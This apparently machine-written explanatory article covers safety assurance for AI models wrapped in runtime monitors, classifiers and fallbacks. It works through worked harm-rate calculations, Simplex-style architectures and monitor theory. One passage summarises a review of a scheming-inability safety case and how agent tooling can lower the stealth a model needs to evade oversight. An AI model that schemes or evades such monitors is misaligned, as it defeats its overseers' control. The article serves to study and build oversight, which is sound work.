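# Assurance claims for fixed base models wrapped by runtime monitors

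## What a wrapped model is and what an assurance case says about it

Companies seldom offer an AI model to the public without other software around it. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which the developer can leave unchanged after training for as long as the product lasts. The surrounding software inspects what users ask and what the model writes, and it can withhold an answer, replace it or send the request to a different model. An *assurance case* for such a product is a structured argument that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. It links a claim about the product to the evidence for that claim and lists the assumptions. Much of the evidence comes from tests of the model by itself, which is a problem because people use the model and the software together.

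The *base model* is the trained model whose weights stay fixed. A *monitor* is a component that watches requests, outputs, actions or the model's internal workings while the system runs and can trigger a response. The *fallback* is what the user gets when the monitor intervenes: a refusal, a safe action or another model's answer. A *patch* is a change the developer makes after testing, without retraining, to correct a specific behaviour. The *wrapped system* is all of these together, as users encounter them.

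### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a chat product how a particular nerve agent attacks the body. The product first joins the question to its system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. An input monitor then scores the text. This monitor is often a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that sorts text into allowed and disallowed. If the score is below a set threshold, the base model writes an answer. Another classifier scores the answer, either as it is being written or once it is finished, and if that score is also low, the user gets the answer. If either score is above the threshold, the user gets the fallback instead. When the input monitor triggers the fallback, the base model may never run.

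*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) studies this arrangement with classifiers for chemical-weapons content. It reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI developer Anthropic, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Most ordinary traffic is harmless, so most of the extra refusals were presumably *false blocks*, interventions on something that did no harm.

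### What monitors read and what they trigger

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors for the software that cars, drones and robots use to interpret camera images and other sensor data. It sorts the monitors by their place in the system. With internal mechanisms, the model itself learns to flag its possible errors, while external mechanisms are separate from the model and read its inputs, internal representations or outputs. The same categories work for language models, with one addition for models that act.

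A monitor that checks only requests needs no access to the base model, so it is easy to build and to move from one product to another. Its limitation is that it applies the same checks whichever model it wraps, even though different models can fail on different inputs.

Monitors on internal activations read the values that pass between a network's layers as it computes, which carry information about how that particular model processes the input. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layers a monitor should read, and found that results varied from one dataset to another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a successor to the 2025 paper, avoids the choice by using a linear probe, in essence a weighted sum, that reads the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The system uses the probe's score to select which exchanges go on to a second stage, where it averages that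 score with one from a small separate classifier. The developers set the threshold so that the system refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats. A probe like this depends on the base model's weights staying fixed, because retraining shifts the activations and the developer must then fit and test the probe again.

Output monitors for image models mostly use the confidence scores that accompany a prediction. This takes little compute, but Ferreira and colleagues note that such methods seem to be worse at detecting the model's mistakes than at detecting unfamiliar inputs. With a language model, the monitor can check the content of the answer the user would receive.

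The addition concerns actions. A model that runs commands or sends messages can do harm before anyone reads its text, so the monitor has to judge each action before it takes effect. Control engineers faced this problem long ago. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, gives the example of a hospital pump that lets a patient release morphine by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient, and the pump must be safe whatever the patient does.

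When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can block, reroute, rewrite or halt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the first two. It is the safety report released in June with the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. When one of the new classifiers on Fable 5 raises an alarm in Anthropic's own apps, the system sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. In the programming interface for outside developers, the system by default blocks the request and returns a reason. The same weights and classifiers therefore form at least two wrapped systems, which differ in their fallback.

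Hidden rewriting is a particular problem for an assurance case, because an outside tester who sees a weak answer cannot tell whether the base model is weak or the wrapper has interfered. Anthropic at first planned to handle requests for help with building frontier AI models by quietly making the answers less effective. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original wording, which lists prompt modification and steering vectors (adjustments to the activations that push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction) among the methods. After a strong public reaction, Anthropic dropped the scheme within 48 hours and replaced it with a visible switch to the older model. An Anthropic manager, Edwin Arbus, later conceded that hiding the intervention from users had been a mistake, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026).

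Halting means stopping the whole activity, as an emergency brake does. The response still has to fit the hazard. In Ferreira and colleagues' braking example, the car stops for a pedestrian but only slows for a moving vehicle, because a car that stopped for every object would be of little use. Halting also works only when standing still is safe, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

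For systems that cannot safely stop, control engineers developed another fallback, a second controller that takes over. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes a way to install new control software while the old system keeps running, and demonstrates it on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacture. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

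Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a slow program, BubbleSort, that they have proved sorts correctly, and a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the fast program inside a verified shell that lets it rearrange the items in a list but never add, delete or alter one. When it finishes, the shell checks in one pass that the items are in order and, if so, the system delivers the list. If they are not in order, or if a timer runs out first, BubbleSort sorts the list instead. The output is correct no matter what the fast program does, and engineers can replace that program without redoing the proof.

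This works because checking a sorted list is far easier than sorting one. Flight commands are harder to check, since often nobody can determine whether a command is correct. Sha therefore checks only whether the aircraft, after executing the command, would still be in a state from which the simple controller can keep it stable. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without establishing that they are correct. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws, which have been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

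The guarantee depends on three conditions that someone has to verify: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switching software, the simple part runs in time, and the simple part works correctly despite every fault the analysis allows for.

Aviation turned the idea into a certification strategy under the name *run-time assurance*. The standards body ASTM published a first standard, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and a second edition in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, set out the parts while the second edition was in preparation. A complex function, which nobody has been able to certify, does the work. A safety monitor watches it, or watches the aircraft as a whole, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when behaviour crosses a threshold. The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the same level of assurance that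 the complex function's job would demand. For every condition in which the complex function operates, the designer must also show that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and that a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer adds one or forbids operation there. (The standard calls this coverage. For AI monitors the word usually has a narrower sense: the share of the base model's harmful outputs or actions that the monitor stops in time.)

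The parts of Simplex correspond closely to those of a wrapped AI model, with the base model as the complex function and the fallback as the recovery function. The strength of the assurance argument transfers less easily, because the trusted components in Simplex are simple enough to verify. The classifiers around a language model are learned models, and the fallback may be one too, as Claude Opus 4.8 is. Nobody has a proof about either, so the assurance case has to rely on measured error rates.

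Aviation and AI also differ in which parts change. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the second edition of F3269, lets manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with as little re-approval as possible, since the certified parts around it stay the same. AI developers instead leave the complex part fixed and keep adjusting the monitors, prompts and fallbacks, which are the parts that the safety argument depends on in aviation.

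Still, Nagarajan and colleagues, citing a 2016 study of autopilots by Hook and colleagues, say that engineers need not treat the complex function as a complete black box and can take partial credit for assurance work already done on it. For a language model, that work is the testing of the base model.

### The form of an assurance case

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, define the assurance of machine learning as the generation of evidence that it is sufficiently safe for its intended use. An assurance case is the document that makes the evidence add up to a reason for trust. In its smallest form it has four lines. Here is an invented one for the chat product above:

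- Claim: fewer than 1 in 500 requests for help with making a nerve agent get a usable answer.
- Argument: a usable answer reaches the user only if the base model writes one and the output monitor misses it.
- Evidence: on 5,000 test requests the base model wrote 100 usable answers, and the monitor stopped 96 of them.
- Assumption: real requests resemble the test requests, and the product runs with the weights, system prompt, monitor and threshold that the developer tested.

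Four usable answers out of 5,000 is a rate of 1 in 1,250. The claim allows a higher rate than that because four is a small count, and the true rate could plausibly be about twice the measured rate. A real assurance case would divide the claim into parts and argue for each.

Now suppose that users complain about false blocks and the developer raises the threshold so that the monitor intervenes less often. The base model's weights haven't changed, but the figure of 96 out of 100 no longer describes the product. The figure of 100 out of 5,000 still does, because the threshold doesn't affect what the base model writes. If the developer had edited the system prompt instead, the weights would also be unchanged, but the figure of 100 out of 5,000 would be in doubt too, because the base model would be answering a different input.

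### Why developers leave the weights alone

The simplest reason to keep the monitor separate from the model is to save time. Ferreira and colleagues point out that when the monitor is built in, every change to it means retraining the whole model. A separate safety team can add an external monitor later. They grant that joint training can give better results on a specific task, but few developers who ship corrections every few weeks would want to retrain the whole model each time.

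Anthropic's June report gives an example of this trade-off. Tests found some regressions in how the new model responded when users talked about suicide and self-harm, as well as weaknesses in child safety. Anthropic addressed these largely by updating the Claude.ai system prompt, and left the correction in training to future releases.

Retraining can also disturb behaviour that the developer has already tested. The same weights serve every task, so an adjustment aimed at one behaviour may shift others, and the earlier test results then, strictly speaking, describe a model that is no longer in use. The developer has to rerun the tests to find out how large the shift is. Successive releases give a rough idea of how unevenly behaviour can change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the newer model ignored explicit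 constraints less often than its predecessors but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. That comparison is between whole releases, so it is weak evidence of what a small corrective retraining would do.

Fixed weights also let a developer serve different customers from one trained model. Anthropic, for example, released one model as Fable 5, with extra safeguards, and as Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. It has continued to do this, most recently with version 5.2, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

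The product's behaviour can still change. The September report found that safety instructions in the Claude.ai system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, with no change to the weights. According to the June report, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers do not trigger and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they do. A cybersecurity test of the bare weights is therefore a poor guide to what a Fable 5 user can get. When Anthropic replaced its hidden rewriting with a visible fallback, it had to revise descriptions throughout a report published two days earlier, and it deleted a footnote about the alignment of models under the old safeguard.

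In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) warn that analysing an AI component alone may overlook risks that arise from its interactions with the rest of the system. They recommend analysing and testing the whole system as well as the component. But a developer who discarded every base-model result whenever a prompt or threshold changed would lose good evidence, some of it from slow and expensive trials with human experts. A result *carries over* if it remains valid evidence for the wrapped system, perhaps only as an upper or lower bound. The developer needs to determine which results carry over, which do so only after a correction, and which must be replaced with new tests.

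## Stating the claim and recording what is unchanged

The invented assurance case for the chat product claimed that fewer than 1 in 500 requests for help with making a nerve agent get a usable answer. That sounds precise, but two competent testers could check it and come back with different numbers. One might type plain questions into the web app, while the other sends disguised ones through the programming interface, where the fallback is different. To make the claim testable, the developer has to settle five points:

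- The harm. "Usable" needs a marking scheme that two chemists would apply in the same way.
- The users. Someone who asks once is a different case from someone who tries 300 rewordings.
- The product surface. The web app and the programming interface may have different prompts, monitors and fallbacks.
- The rate. A developer can count failures per request, per conversation or per person, and the same product gets a different figure each time.
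- The period. The claim needs an end date and an estimate of how many such requests will arrive before it.

A fuller version would say that from 1 October to 31 December, with the product in configuration C, fewer than 1 in 500 requests by ordinary account holders to the web app for help making a nerve agent get an answer that scores 3 or higher on marking scheme S. This covers neither the programming interface nor determined attackers, so each needs its own claim. The period matters because the expected harm depends on the number of requests as well as the rate. If 20,000 such requests arrive in the quarter, the claim allows almost 40 usable answers, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

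In their safety-argument templates for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use the term *concretion* for this kind of step, which defines some aspect of a claim more precisely. They point out that top claims such as "the system is adequately safe" are usually too vague for any evidence to support or refute.

### What a vague scope cost DeepMind's reviewers

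In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. To do so, a model would need both great skill at evading oversight and a basic grasp of its own situation, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

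*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review by six people, each working about a day a week for three months. Many of the problems they found were in the top claim, that a given model in a given deployment could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. DeepMind had set no threshold for severe harm. In another paper, DeepMind described such incidents as ones that significantly harm humanity, and left the exact line to society. The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within the laboratory or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. "AI model" could mean the language model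 alone or together with its tools, memory and guardrails.

The missing system boundary weakened the evidence most. The reviewers described the system themselves as eleven components, ranging from the person who assigns a task to the incident-response process, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. The other ten can make up for what the model lacks. A model can learn about its deployment from stored memory and prompts, and an agent framework can chain individually harmless steps into a harmful sequence, so a model that fails a stealth test by itself may need less stealth in use. The reviewers judged that the stealth results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment.

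The reviewers held the case to the standard of a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. Bloomfield also helped to create the method that the team applied, so the team's complaints about notation shouldn't count for much. The complaint about the boundary is more serious, because nobody can match a test to a product without knowing what the product includes. Because the boundary was unclear, the reviewers also spent time reconstructing a system description and a threat analysis that they could have requested at the start if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind.

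### Dividing the claim between the parts

Once the boundary is settled, the developer can make a separate claim about each part. Bloomfield and colleagues offer a template, written for a vehicle sensor that contains a learned component. It has one claim about the sensor, one about the *guards* (their word for monitors) and one about the recovery actions. A *side claim*, which justifies a step in the argument, must then establish that the three together give the system the required property. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the structure is unremarkable and that the difficult reasoning goes into the side claim.

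The template distinguishes guards by what they watch. Environment guards check for conditions in which the learned part performs badly, such as poor light. Health guards check its internal state, and behaviour guards compare its inputs and outputs with set bounds. The input classifier, activation probe and output classifier of a chat product occupy roughly the same positions, but they look for harmful content, while the template's guards look for signs that the sensor is malfunctioning. A language model may be working perfectly when it produces harmful content, such as a clear and correct explanation of a nerve agent.

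For the nerve-agent claim, the division might be as follows. The numbers are invented targets.

| Part | What it must deliver | What must be true of the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Writes usable answers to at most 1 in 40 requests | The product sends it the recorded system prompt and uses the recorded sampling settings |
| Output monitor | Stops at least 93 of every 100 usable answers before the user can read them | It receives the whole answer, and the answers resemble the ones in its own test |
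| Fallback | Gives almost no usable answers itself | It receives the full request and runs with its own recorded version and prompt |
| Integration | Sends every answer through the monitor, and sends nothing if the monitor crashes or times out | No other software gives users access to the base model |

If the base model writes usable answers to 1 in 40 requests and the monitor misses 7 in 100 of those answers, then 7 in 4,000 requests receive a usable answer. The top claim allows fewer than 8 in 4,000, which leaves less than 1 in 4,000 for the fallback and the integration together. The two rates can be multiplied only because the monitor's miss rate is for usable answers from this base model rather than from another model.

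Each row of the table is a *contract*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends such contracts for vehicles and robots with large learned components. Zheng and colleagues adopt the assume-guarantee style, in which the engineer writes down the conditions under which a part should work and the properties its output should then have. They caution that writing a contract guarantees nothing by itself, and that contracts for learned parts often have to be probabilistic. They also want a part to report an unknown or degraded status when its conditions fail. Suppose the monitor's developers have tested it only on English and the base model answers in Welsh. The monitor should then return "unknown" instead of a low score, and the integration contract must state what happens to the answer. Blocking is the safe choice,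 but it will also block some acceptable answers for Welsh speakers.

Bloomfield and colleagues challenge their own template with *defeaters*, reasons why a claim might not hold, which they collected in workshops. Several apply directly to chat products. A guard may be so slow that the user has read half the answer before it triggers. It may perform poorly in the same situations as the component it monitors. A guard that triggers too often can make the wider system less safe, for example by blocking a poison-control question. A developer can turn each defeater into a test or a line in a contract.

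The automotive industry has long assured parts before the rest of the vehicle exists. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, a supplier can develop a *safety element out of context*, such as a chip that may be used in many different cars. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and a surrounding design, develops the chip to meet them, and hands over its assumptions and evidence. The carmaker then checks every assumption against the actual vehicle. If an assumption doesn't hold, someone has to analyse the difference and change the chip, the vehicle or the argument. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes something similar for assurance cases in general, in which a manufacturer builds its case on its suppliers' cases.

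A base model is in much the same position as the chip. Its developer tests it before anyone has settled the final prompt, monitor and fallback, and other companies may later build products on it. The third column of the table then lists the assumptions that the product team has to check. However, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, insist that safety claims about a learned component make sense only for a particular system, role and environment. A supplier therefore can't establish in advance that the model is safe, but it can establish that the model, with a specific prompt, wrote usable answers to 100 of 5,000 requests, and a product team can work with that result.

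### The configuration record

The contracts refer to prompts, versions and settings that someone must record. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a machine-readable format that ties each test result to exactly what was tested. Each entry has fields for the property's identifier, a description in words, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. In one example, the metric is accuracy under a specified attack, the value is 0.85, and the context names the network architecture, dataset and software version. The evidence field links to the test log and includes a cryptographic hash of the model, a short string that changes if anyone alters the model file.

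For a wrapped language model the context field has to be much longer. It should cover at least these items:

- Weights: the hash of the file, plus the hash of any adapter loaded with it. A product name is too loose, since developers update models between major releases.
- Numerical precision: the number of bits per weight and per calculation, with the serving software and the type of chip. Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits produces a different model in practice. Even at the same precision, a chip that adds numbers in another order can get slightly different results, which sometimes tips the choice between two nearly equal words.
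- Input assembly: the system prompt, the format that joins it to the user's text, the documents the product retrieves, and whatever it remembers from earlier sessions.
- Sampling settings: temperature and other rules for choosing each word, and the maximum length of an answer.
- Effort: how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets.
- Tools: every tool the model can call, with its version, permissions and network access.
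- Monitors: the version of each, what it reads, its threshold, when it runs, and what happens if it fails.
- Fallback: which refusal text or model the user gets, with the fallback model's own version and prompt, and whether the product notifies the user.
- Surface and people: the app or interface, the types of account, and who reviews alerts and can shut the system down.
- The test: the requests, the marking scheme, the number of trials, the date and the logs.

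The sampling settings are easy to leave out, but they can change a result a great deal. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The temperature *T* adjusts these probabilities before the software picks a token, by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose the model has a 0.9 probability of starting a refusal and a 0.1 probability of starting to comply. At temperature 1 it complies in 10% of attempts, at 0.5 in about 1%, and at 2 in 25%. A developer who tests at 0.5 but lets customers choose their own temperature has not measured how often the model will comply at the settings those customers choose.

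The record should also state how much sampling and reasoning each capability test allowed. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that repeated sampling and longer reasoning get more capability from a model, sometimes using about as much compute as a small training run. A test that allows one short attempt per question may therefore understate what a patient user can get from the same weights.

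When the product changes, the team compares the new record with the old one to see which contracts need new evidence. Software can do this comparison, but combining the results is harder. Zhao suggests rules that compute a system's properties from those of its parts. In Zhao's example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote, and a cautious rule might assign the pair the lower score. That score is too high for some designs. If the two models fail on different inputs and the system needs both to be right, it could succeed only 40% of the time. Such a rule therefore can't replace the side claim about how the parts work together.

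### Where an intervention acts

Unchanged weights are not enough to determine which tests still apply, as the edited system prompt in the earlier example showed. Developers' additions act outside the model, on its input, or inside its computation.

Here f(x) denotes all the answers the base model might give to an input x, with their probabilities. A monitor that withholds an answer acts outside the model. The model computes f(x) as it did in the test, and the surrounding software then determines what the user gets. If the model wrote a usable answer to a given request 2% of the time before the monitor was added, it still writes one 2% of the time afterward.

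Editing the system prompt changes the input from x to x′, so the answer is now f(x′) instead of f(x). The function f is the same, but the old tests didn't measure it at x′. The new answer may be close to the old one, but one added sentence sometimes turns a refusal into an answer, so testing is the only way to find out how an edit changes the output.

Steering and adapters act inside the model's computation. Steering adds a fixed vector *v*, scaled by a strength α, to the activations *h* at a chosen layer, so later layers receive *h* + α*v*. An adapter is a small set of extra trained numbers. In a common design, it adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*, to a large weight matrix *W*, which the developer leaves unchanged. Either way, the model computes a different function, and its response may change for any input. An engineer can add *BA* to *W* once, save the sum as a new weights file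 and discard the adapter, and the outputs will be the same apart from rounding. An adapted model therefore has unchanged weights only in the sense that the original file still exists, and for the purposes of evidence it is a retrained model.

Whether a component changes the base model's response depends on where it acts, which may differ from where it reads. A probe reads the model's activations, but if it can only trigger a refusal, it leaves f(x) unchanged. A router that sends some requests to another model also acts from outside. It leaves each of the base model's responses unchanged, but it changes which requests the model receives and so can change its average failure rate. In a conversation, when a monitor replaces an answer with a refusal, the refusal becomes part of the history and changes the model's next input. Temperature falls between the categories because it takes effect after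 the model has computed its probabilities, but each chosen word then becomes input for the next. It is safer to treat a new temperature as a change to the response.

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for controlling deployed AI systems and found that fine-tuning (further training by someone else) removes the controls inside a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive it. But platform controls depend on whoever runs the platform. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home doesn't install the monitor, so a claim about the wrapped system can't cover that use.

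### Trusting the guards or the model

The division in the table does not settle how much of the safety argument each part should carry. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want to place as little trust as possible in the learned component and as much as possible in simpler guards around it. They see this approach as one end of a spectrum, with building confidence in the model itself at the other. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) contrast "safe use of AI" with "safe AI", and advise developers to pursue the former and stop trying to align models.

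They argue that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, whereas nobody knows exactly how a large neural network works. Training suppresses bad outputs, but some defects will always remain because there are huge numbers of them and each is rare. Barrett and colleagues say that safety engineers typically have to demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems capable of severe harm, and that no known method can do this by testing a black box. Zheng and colleagues likewise reject making the learned model the trusted core of a physical system.

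Paterson and colleagues take the other approach, building a safety case for the learned component in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Their method still begins from the safety requirements of the whole system, so it is compatible with guards. The strongest reason for doing this work is that a guard can miss errors that look normal. Bloomfield and colleagues concede in their 2021 templates that a sensor's output may be wrong and unstable while staying within the permitted range, in which case the guard will do nothing. However, Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers. Every picture in their road-sign example has a right answer, whereas a request for advice has many acceptable answers, and nobody can list all the unacceptable ones in advance.

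Open-ended text causes at least as much difficulty for the guards. According to the 2021 templates, a monitor is feasible only if designers can identify a region of behaviour that is safe and still useful, and can describe it in terms that are easier to assure than the learned component. Designers can do this easily for an aircraft's speed, but no short rule separates a chemistry lesson from a weapons recipe. So the guard becomes a learned model, which the 2021 templates avoided because its behaviour might be unverifiable. Bloomfield and Rushby accept in their 2025 paper that checking a language model will probably involve more AI, and they ask for checkers that are diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor.

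Requiring diversity is right, but requiring greater reliability is too strict for this purpose. In the chat product's original test, the base model failed on 2% of requests and the monitor missed 4% of the usable answers. The monitor was less reliable by that crude comparison, yet it reduced the number of usable answers that reached users by 96%, because it usually worked on the cases where the base model failed. In the 2021 templates' example of the same point, five sensors that are each right 90% of the time have a majority verdict that is right 99.1% of the time, but only if their errors are independent.

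Neither the base model nor the monitor alone would support the developer's claim that fewer than 1 request in 500 gets a usable answer. Without the monitor, 1 in 50 gets one. If the base model always complied and the monitor's catch rate stayed the same, 1 in 25 would.

Simple guards work best when the model acts through tools. A rule that lets an agent write files in only one folder, or a machine with no network connection, contains nothing learned, and engineers can verify it much as Sha verified the shell around the sorting program. Such a guard holds whatever the base model does, even after its weights change. It covers only what a rule can express, though. If the agent may send email, a permission check can restrict the recipients, but judging whether a message is fraudulent takes a learned monitor or a person. For text, the developer therefore has to rely on measurements of both the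 monitor and the base model, and many of the base-model measurements were made before the wrapper existed.

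## Deciding which base-model test results carry over

A developer can see which of those earlier measurements still count by following one request through the product. Suppose the base model receives exactly the input it received in its test, and the monitor then either passes the answer or blocks it. If the monitor passes it, the user gets a harmful answer only if the base model wrote one. If the monitor blocks it, the user gets the fallback, which may also be harmful. Only one of these can happen, so their probabilities add up:

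P(harm, system) = P(harm and pass) + P(block) × P(harm from fallback, given block)

The first term can't exceed the base model's own harm rate, because the monitor can only pass harmful answers that the model wrote. Suppose tests established that the base model answers at most 1 in 1,000 requests harmfully, and the fallback is a harmless fixed refusal. Then the same limit applies to the wrapped system, even if nobody has tested the monitor. This also holds for input monitors. The base model never sees the requests they block, but its own test shows how it would have answered them.

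If the fallback is another model, the harm rate can rise above the base model's, but only through requests that the monitor blocks and the fallback answers harmfully when the base model would have answered harmlessly. The developer has to bound how often this happens and add that to the bound on the harm rate. A refusal also counts if it causes harm, as when the monitor blocks a poison-control question.

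Usefulness results don't carry over in the same way, because a monitor can block good answers as well as bad ones. The share of requests that get a useful answer may fall by as much as the share that the monitor blocks. Even if tests show that the base model gives a useful answer to at least 95% of requests, we can't use that result to judge the wrapped system's usefulness until someone measures how often the monitor blocks answers. Bensalem and colleagues describe the extreme case of a monitor that blocks every answer, which makes the system safe but useless.

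### A million requests

Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 requests, and the base model would answer 1,000 of them harmfully. The monitor blocks 900 of those answers and 2% of the other 999,000. Blocked requests go to a fallback, an older model that answers harmfully on 5% of the 900 and 0.01% of the rest.

| Base model's answer | Requests | Blocked | Harmful answers passed | Harmful answers from the fallback |
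|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 45 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 19,980 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,880 | 100 | 47 |

Users therefore get 147 harmful answers. The monitor stops 90% of the base model's harmful answers, but the total falls by only 85% because the fallback produces some of its own.

The fallback gives harmful answers to 47 of the 20,880 blocked requests, or about 0.23%. The monitor selects dangerous requests, so the fallback receives far more of them than a test on harmless requests would contain. If the developer had run such a test, found a rate of 0.01%, less than a twentieth of the actual rate, and applied it to all the blocked requests, they would have predicted only 2 harmful answers from the fallback, for a total of 102.

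Bensalem and colleagues draw a similar distinction for systems that contain a learned vision component. An average error rate for the component is enough if its failures are independent of failures elsewhere in the system, but if they are correlated, the argument must include claims about particular inputs. Two language models from one developer may well have been trained on similar data, so correlated failures are likely. If the older model answered half of the 900 harmfully instead of 5%, users would get 552 harmful answers, and the same monitor would have removed less than half of the harm.

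To measure the fallback properly, the developer can save blocked requests from a trial, send them to the fallback and grade the answers. A random sample is inefficient because the base model would answer only about 43 of 1,000 blocked requests harmfully, and the fallback would answer about two of those 43 harmfully. It is better to sample these requests separately from the rest and weight the results afterwards.

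The bound from the base-model test is valid here but loose. Without knowing the monitor's coverage, the developer could claim only that there will be at most 1,002 harmful answers, which is the base model's 1,000 plus the 2 that the fallback adds on harmless requests. A claim close to 147 depends on the coverage figure, which has to come from a test on this base model's failures. If the base model answered 950,000 of the requests well and the fallback were a plain refusal, the monitor could remove up to 19,980 good answers. The developer could then promise good answers to 93% of requests instead of 95%.

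### What a monitor can enforce

The principle that withholding output cannot add harm is a special case of an older result in computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He asked which rules such a monitor can enforce whatever the program does.

He proved that it can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. An observer can judge each run of the program by itself, and once a run has broken the rule, nothing later can repair it. "Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property, but "Deliver the service once the customer has paid" is not, because a seller who hasn't delivered yet still might, and halting the seller would guarantee that the service never arrives.

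Removing runs therefore never breaks a safety property. If every run of the base model obeys the rule, so do the runs that remain, whichever runs the monitor removes. The inequality for harm rates applies the same reasoning to frequencies. Schneider also points out that a stricter monitor may forbid harmless runs, and that the strictest possible monitor forbids every run.

Removing runs can break rules that concern the whole set of runs. Schneider's example is information flow. A program leaks a secret if its output varies with the secret from one run to another, which no single run can reveal. The set of all conceivable runs shows no such correlation, but removing some of them can create one. Equal treatment of user groups can fail in the same way, since a base model may answer two groups equally well until a monitor removes more of one group's answers.

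A rule that nobody waits longer than ten seconds is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because stopping the program doesn't stop time from passing.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), gave the monitor more power. Their *edit automaton* can hold back a program's actions, release them later or insert actions of its own. They require it to be *sound*, meaning that everything observed from outside obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. In a chat product, missed harmful answers violate soundness and false blocks violate transparency.

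The ability to hold text back matters for output monitors. Suppose every answer that mentions a drug dose must also contain a warning. If the user reads the answer as the model writes it, the monitor can only cut it off. When a dose has appeared without a warning, the next sentence might still add one, so stopping the answer risks interrupting a good one and letting it continue risks exposing the user to a bad one. A monitor that holds the text back until the warning appears avoids both mistakes. Ligatti and colleagues proved that monitors that can hold actions back and release them later enforce strictly more rules than monitors that can only halt. For runs that always end, as chat answers do, such a monitor can enforce any rule that a program can check, provided that an empty output obeys the rule. Schneider had earlier thought that substituting an acceptable step for a bad one made no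 material difference.

A monitor can't hold back an action once it has left the system, so it has to decide whether to allow the action beforehand, with less information. For example, it must decide whether an agent can send an email without seeing the reply.

Both papers assume that the monitor applies the rule correctly. Ligatti and colleagues explicitly require that a program can decide, for every finite run, whether the rule holds. No program can do that for "this answer would help someone make a nerve agent". A classifier instead enforces with certainty the rule that users receive nothing it scores above a given threshold. The theorems apply fully to that rule, but they don't establish how closely it matches the harm in the safety claim.

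A developer who installs a published guard model adopts its definition of harm, which can be a poor match for the one in the assurance case. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three such models on the same sentences and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60 with each other. Llama-Guard reached only 0.34 and 0.30 with the other two, partly because it enforces a different policy. On sentences that a set of simpler filters had let through, more than two thirds of its "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy.

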